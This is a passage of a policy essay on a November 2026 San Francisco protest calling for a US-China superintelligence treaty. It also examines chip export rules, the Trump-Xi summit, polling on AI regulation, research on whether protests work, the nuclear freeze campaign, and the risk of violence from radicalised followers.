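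On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the new rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

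The rule closes a gap in the older export controls, which applied to chips that crossed a border. A Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in another country, send its training code and data there over the internet, and get back a trained model without any chip entering China. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a license. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that China was probably many years behind.

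Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This could affect the race considerably, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 had narrowed the American lead in July. However, a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to make it sound damaging.

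For people who think pressure will bring China to the table, as Chris McGuire does, the rule was well timed. Xi went into the meeting knowing that his companies might fall further behind. But neither side's account gives any sign that he offered anything in return. To him, the rule must look like a pause that applies only to China, because it slows Chinese laboratories and leaves American ones free to continue. He cannot learn from it whether the United States would ever accept a limit on itself, which is what he would need to know in an assurance game.

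The rule could both help and hinder verification. A data center operator that needs a license has to find out which companies use its chips, and treaty inspectors could use those records. In the longer run, Chinese companies that cannot buy or rent American chips will depend on Chinese ones, which would make access to factories in China more important.

The United States and nine allies concluded a pact on AI supply chains in the same week. If the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines organize as an American bloc first, Beijing may find it harder to accept them later as neutral hosts for inspections.

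Chip politics were unusually heated even before Trump landed. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said that the allegations did not come up in the presidents' meeting, and he played down his differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over how strict the chip controls should be. Analysts quoted in the broadcaster CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), in The Washington Sun, reports that by 3 December members of Congress were considering tighter controls in the annual defense bill.

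### What followed by early December

The Super Intelligence Dialogue was due to meet by November, but as of early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session. They may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. He Lifeng attended the Shenzhen meeting and Bessent was on the trip, so the two officials most likely to run the dialogue had a chance to talk.

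Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will also have to discuss the tariff cuts and the truce there, which will again leave less time for AI. Stop The AI Race does not appear to have responded publicly to the Shenzhen results.

The next proposal for an international agreement came from Britain on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek what Burnham calls a "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

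Burnham's warning is very close to Trazzi's, but his remedy is much milder. The compact he describes would not ban superintelligence or stop anyone from training a larger model. It would still go further than what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen by including independent checks, since neither leader is reported to have offered any form of verification. It would also extend to many countries the disclosure of incidents that the United States and China have so far promised only to each other.

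The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives Britain a way to bring them into the same agreement. But the group works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Xi could easily sign a sentence about human control, since he said almost the same thing in Shenzhen. Trump would be harder to persuade, because he had told the APEC leaders eleven days earlier that he opposed global rules, and a compact among twenty governments is more global than anything he and Xi discussed. Burnham could make the compact mild enough for Trump to accept, but then it would probably not constrain the companies much.

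Britain has not set an example by passing its own AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. His position is reasonable because a British law would not bind any of the leading American or Chinese developers at home. But the companies and the American and Chinese governments use the same argument to justify waiting for others to act.

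## How a protest could influence governments and companies

There is no known evidence that the protest on 14 November changed a decision by any government or AI company. Protests rarely get results within days, but they can work more slowly by influencing the press, voters, elected officials, company staff and the protesters themselves. Social scientists have measured some of these effects in much larger movements.

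### What researchers have measured

People tend to protest where opinion is already moving their way, so it is hard to tell whether a protest changed anything. *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to get around this problem. It studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain keeps some people at home, so if two counties have the same usual chance of rain in April and it rains in only one on the day, the difference in their later votes should come from the difference in rally attendance.

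The study compared 2,758 counties, counting a county as rainy if it had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day of the protests. On average, 15% of a county's population voted Republican in the 2010 House of Representatives elections, and the share was 1.04 percentage points higher where the day had been dry. The study estimated that each additional protester added about 12 Republican votes. Rain on other April days from 1980 to 2008 did not have as large an effect, which makes a coincidence unlikely. But rain may also have kept reporters away, so some of the votes attributed to protesters may have been due to press coverage.

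The Harvard Crimson (2013) gives the study's national estimate as 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes from 440,000 to 810,000 protesters. That is about seven votes per protester, though the exact multiplier is uncertain.

According to PoliSciData's summary of Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the 1960s, nonviolent protests were associated with a 1.6 to 2.5% rise in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties. Violence by protesters in 1968 probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans and may have decided that year's presidential election.

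Wasow used rainfall to study only the violent protests. Dickens, in *Do protests work*, points out that the nonviolent ones may have been in counties that were already becoming more Democratic. His review covers five studies that used weather or similar chance events to isolate the effect of protests. He rejected the study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests because rain in six of nine earlier periods also seemed to predict the votes.

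Dickens combined studies of the Tea Party, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970, and found an average gain of 1.59 percentage points in votes or support. Because researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished, he also ran the calculation with an imaginary no-effect study added for each real one, which cut the gain to 0.80 points. He is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. He discloses that he gave money to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work.

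All of these protests were large, national and American, and Dickens doubts that the results apply to small protests or to more radical demands. The Tea Party estimate of 12 votes per protester does not justify crediting the 150-person San Francisco march with 1,800 votes, because the circumstances were very different. The Tea Party rallied in 542 counties on one day, with an average of 815 people in each. Attendance varied so widely that many of its rallies must have been about as small as the San Francisco march, but each was part of a national event.

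Tea Party supporters could also vote Republican, but people who want a treaty on superintelligence have no obvious party to vote for. The US midterms took place eleven days before the protest, so any effect on Congress through elections would have to last until 2028. That is possible, since Madestam and colleagues found effects of the Tea Party protests after 19 months.

### Press coverage

A protest can reach far more people through the news than in the street. In the Tea Party study, rain on the protest day reduced coverage of the movement by about one article per local newspaper that week, or 20 to 25% of the usual coverage. The difference then mostly disappeared, but it returned around a few dates such as the next year's tax day. Newspapers seem to cover a protest when it happens and then stop until the next one.

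The San Francisco organizers got this first kind of attention by choosing a date just before the summit. That attention could have influenced the summit only if reporters had then asked American or Chinese officials about a treaty and the officials had felt they needed an answer. It is unclear whether any reporter asked. No reported remark by Trump or Xi in Shenzhen mentions the protest.

Breaking the law can attract more attention with fewer people. On 10 August 2026, just over 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses an OpenAI office. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that police arrested 13 of them after two hours. The group was a fifth the size of the November protest, but the technology press still published an article about it.

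Activists have long worried that such tactics win attention but lose support. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments that partly support this worry. People who learned about extreme climate protests felt less support for the protesters than people who learned about moderate ones, but they became more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it. This surprised the researchers, because studies of other movements had found that extreme protest eroded support. Opinions of the protesters may matter more for a treaty on superintelligence, because many people have never thought about one, whereas most already had a view on climate change.

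### Public opinion

Many Americans agree with part of what the protesters want. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64% includes people who would wait for proof, and they might accept OpenAI's plan for successive limits if they thought the safeguards were good enough. StopAI's members would not accept it.

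Most voters seem to favor regulating AI despite the race with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a survey of 1,741 registered voters from 5 to 18 February 2026. Respondents consistently preferred rules on AI to keeping the American lead when asked to weigh the two directly. This is awkward for politicians who use China as their reason not to regulate. But rules that slow development somewhat are much milder than a ban, and neither survey included a question about a treaty with China. A treaty might be more popular than acting alone because China would have to stop too, or less popular because many Americans would expect China to cheat.

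Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) says dozens of polls show strong support in both parties for aggressive regulation or prohibition. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation, so it had a reason to choose the polls that best supported its position and describe them in the strongest terms.

Politicians care more about what will change a vote than about what people tell pollsters. Someone can support a ban on superintelligence in a poll and then vote entirely on the price of food. The 2025 finding that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI suggests that many people who support a ban don't consider it very urgent.

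Data centers look like a stronger electoral issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, while 21% supported them. The 31% who were strongly opposed outnumbered all the supporters. A county official who approves a data center can therefore expect opposition from voters who care about the issue, which a senator who ignores superintelligence probably does not face for now.

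Some campaigners think the message is part of the problem. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* asks why warnings of catastrophe have failed to resonate, and cites a randomized trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms from AI. It did not test protests, so it cannot show how a march outside OpenAI affects people who hear about it.

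All of these surveys predate the November protest, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. A new survey probably couldn't either, because a sample of 1,330 people has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, or about seven million American adults.

### Elected officials

Politicians who agree with campaigners may still do nothing if they lack public support. In February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI at its conference in Brussels that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI concludes that experts can persuade politicians, but only organized voters can make it politically safe for them to act.

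The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. The November protesters showed unity by making a single demand and commitment by giving up a Saturday, but there were only 150 of them. A member of Congress could reasonably conclude that they cared a great deal but that almost no one else in San Francisco cared enough to attend.

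Larger protests seem to influence legislators. Madestam and colleagues found that members of Congress voted more conservatively after large Tea Party rallies in their districts, and that Democratic incumbents were more likely to retire where dry weather had allowed larger rallies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilize the public over AI risk, reports that scholars have credited nearly 300 interest groups with a measurable effect on American policy since 1945. This shows that groups outside government can change policy, but it is little help in estimating their chance of success because it leaves out the groups that tried and failed.

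The AI industry also has far more money for elections. By early March 2026, political action committees that favor AI had raised almost $200 million, more than twice as much as those that favor regulation, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Meta alone planned to spend $65 million on the midterms.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the main attempt to ban superintelligence through American law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

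The protesters' demand does not include a way to stop developers before they build the forbidden system. The bill's list of precursors is meant to provide one, but it also makes the bill easier to attack. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. If so, it would cover much more than superintelligence and could affect products that voters use every day.

In November, Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban. Both men had supported the cause before the protest, so their later statements are poor evidence that the protest influenced them.

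The protesters want a conditional agreement, but an American ban would bind OpenAI and leave Chinese companies free to continue. Supporters could answer that a ban would make a treaty easier to reach, because China would have less reason to doubt American intentions and the United States would already have the means to enforce its side. Congress could also make the ban take effect only once China had adopted a similar one.

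A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 members voted, more than a bill needs. Sanders and his allies could not reach that number without many Republicans, and Republicans have little reason to defy a president who opposes global rules on AI. Trump could instead make an executive agreement with Xi without the Senate's approval, but a later president could abandon it more easily than a treaty.

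### Company staff

Protesters outside a company's office can also appeal to its employees. In early March 2026, about three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI to object to its contract with the US military. They chanted "Quit your job!" and wrote it on the pavement in chalk. Platformer's reporter saw a few people who seemed to be employees walk in and out, avoiding eye contact.

That protest was on a Tuesday. Fewer employees would have been in the building on a Saturday in November, so if Stop The AI Race wants to influence staff, it may have to protest on a working day, even though fewer protesters would come.

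Employees have leverage because the companies compete for them and would struggle to replace a whole team. Protesters are unlikely to tell AI researchers anything new about the danger, and the warnings that moved their colleagues in 2026 mostly came from other insiders, such as Jacob Coxon. A march might help more by showing worried employees that the public would support them if they spoke up. For that to matter, some of them would then have to refuse work, organize or resign, and say that the protest was one of their reasons. No employee is known to have done so since 14 November.

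In the weeks after the protest, both companies made announcements about slowing down. On 22 November OpenAI proposed shared limits based on perplexity, and on 30 November Anthropic announced its training delay. The companies had been debating slowdowns since the summer and neither gave the protest as a reason, so the protest should not be credited with either announcement.

The military dispute offers slightly better evidence that public pressure can influence a company. By the end of that week in March, OpenAI was reportedly trying to add more safeguards to its contract, after an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public. But posts about quitting ChatGPT were also getting tens of thousands of upvotes on Reddit, and a company preparing to sell shares probably worries more about losing customers than about a chalk protest by three dozen people.

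### Recruitment

Small protests can matter if they produce larger ones. Good weather raised turnout at the 2009 Tea Party rallies, which led to bigger rallies a year later and 14 to 16% more in donations to one of the movement's political committees. Madestam and colleagues think the main reason was personal contact. Many founders of local groups first met each other at a rally, and the groups kept going after the news coverage stopped.

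Something like this may be happening on a small scale in San Francisco. Platformer's reporter saw people joking together and exchanging contact details at the March protest over the military contract. She called the group "the first draft" of a movement.

But if protests were bringing in many new people, Stop The AI Race's crowds should be growing, and so far they show no sign of it. November's crowd was about the size of the first one in March and smaller than July's, and no larger action is known to have followed. Three marches are too few to establish a trend, though, and the weather or a rival event could explain the drop from July.

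PauseAI expects movements to grow in bursts. It cites the organizers Mark and Paul Engler, who write of a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event suddenly brings in people far beyond a movement's usual supporters. PauseAI argues that the movement has to be ready beforehand because the opportunity passes quickly.

September 2026 looked like such a moment, but the march that Stop The AI Race called after Coxon's resignation drew only about two dozen people. This suggests the movement could not yet get many alarmed people to attend a protest at short notice. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years and expected to run out of money in October.

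### The nuclear freeze campaign

The closest precedent for a protest aimed at a treaty between two rival powers is the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. In its founding appeal, written in 1980, the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, each on the condition that the other did too. Like Trazzi's demand, her proposal answered the objection that a country acting alone would fall behind.

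On 12 June 1982, about a million people marched in New York for a nuclear freeze and disarmament, during a United Nations special session on disarmament. That was more than 6,000 times as many people as protested outside OpenAI. The same year, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that had it on the ballot.

Congress took up the movement's demand. In August 1982, the House of Representatives rejected a resolution for a nuclear freeze by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983, after the midterm elections, it passed one by 278 to 149. But the Senate voted down a freeze that October, and the House's resolution did not bind President Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze and continued to build new weapons. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Polls found that most Americans wanted one too, but this evidently did not decide their votes.

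In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the intermediate-range missile treaty, whose inspections might serve as a model for AI. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to it. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of the movement against the bomb, gives them a large share of the credit. In 1981, after huge marches in Western Europe, Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles planned for the region if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The terms of the 1987 treaty were close to that offer.

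Others give the credit to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons, or to the Western governments that deployed the missiles in 1983 despite the protests. The deployment gave the United States something to trade. The freeze that the campaign proposed would, in 1982, have kept the American missiles out of Europe and left the Soviet ones in place, so it could have prevented the better deal that came later.

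Both accounts may be partly right. Protesters probably made it harder for Reagan to avoid negotiating, but they did not decide what he negotiated or when. Even if the protests helped bring about the treaty, it came five and a half years after the march in New York, which is a long time if Trazzi is right about how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

The freeze campaign also had advantages that AI protesters lack. People knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and they had been negotiating over nuclear arms for more than a decade, whereas the American and Chinese governments have barely begun to talk about AI.

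Neither movement could put the same pressure on both governments. When a small independent peace group formed in Moscow in June 1982, the Soviet authorities harassed and arrested its members and put one of its founders in a psychiatric hospital. Protesters in San Francisco or Paris likewise cannot make Xi lose an election. They could influence him only indirectly, for instance if their pressure led Trump to make an offer that Chinese officials wanted to accept.

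### Violence, mixed demands and polarization

A violent act by one person can damage a peaceful movement. The man accused of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026 also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had written on PauseAI's public Discord server the previous December, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

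PauseAI said that none of his 34 messages there contained an explicit call to violence. StopAI said he had joined its online forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him it would, and he stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of StopAI's founders was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group in a dispute over whether to give up nonviolence, and he was still missing in April. StopAI says it removed him and its other founder, Guido Reichstadter, in 2025. Holly Elmore had earlier expelled both men from her organization, PauseAI US, because they wanted to break the law in protests.

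Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, told Goldman that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalize young and anxious followers even without any call to violence. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone might think an attack on it is justified. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame attacks on the mere existence of these groups. He warns that ignoring people's concerns can itself feed resentment and, among a few people, violence.

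One suspect's case can't settle that disagreement. A movement that believes the danger is real can't simply stop talking about it, but it can make attacks unacceptable and offer people another way to act. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, suggested this when she said that nonviolent organizing gives them "something other than violence to do".

Wasow's results suggest that violence would hurt the cause by shifting attention from the protesters' demands to public order. But he studied the riots of the 1960s, which were far more destructive than anything AI protesters have done. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos urges caution about applying those lessons today. A lone attacker may do less political damage than a riot, especially if protest groups condemn him quickly.

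Peaceful lawbreaking might help more moderate groups. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that support for a more moderate climate organization rose, perhaps because it looked reasonable by comparison. If the same happened with AI, StopAI's blockades could help Stop The AI Race. But people easily confuse the two groups, and Social Change Lab thinks the effect works best in large movements where the distinction is clear.

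Mixed demands are a problem even when protesters behave well. At the March protest over the military contract, people talked about surveillance, data centers, billionaires, jobs and extinction, and a reporter covering it wondered whether they were a coalition at all. The students who occupied the Washington lobby in August spoke of jobs, clean drinking water and technology companies' influence on elections. As with the October walkout, a politician could satisfy many of these people without mentioning superintelligence. The freeze campaign's million marchers also disagreed about a lot, but they shared one demand that Congress could vote on.

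Polarization may be the hardest of these risks to avoid. The Tea Party gained influence mainly by bringing more Republican voters to the polls rather than by winning over Democrats, but a treaty needs support from both parties. Its best-known allies in Congress are currently on the left, while Trump has called existential fears about AI a conspiracy. Concern about jobs already differs by party. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32% of Republicans. If opposition to superintelligence becomes associated with Democrats, the protests could grow much larger and still leave a treaty short of 67 Senate votes.
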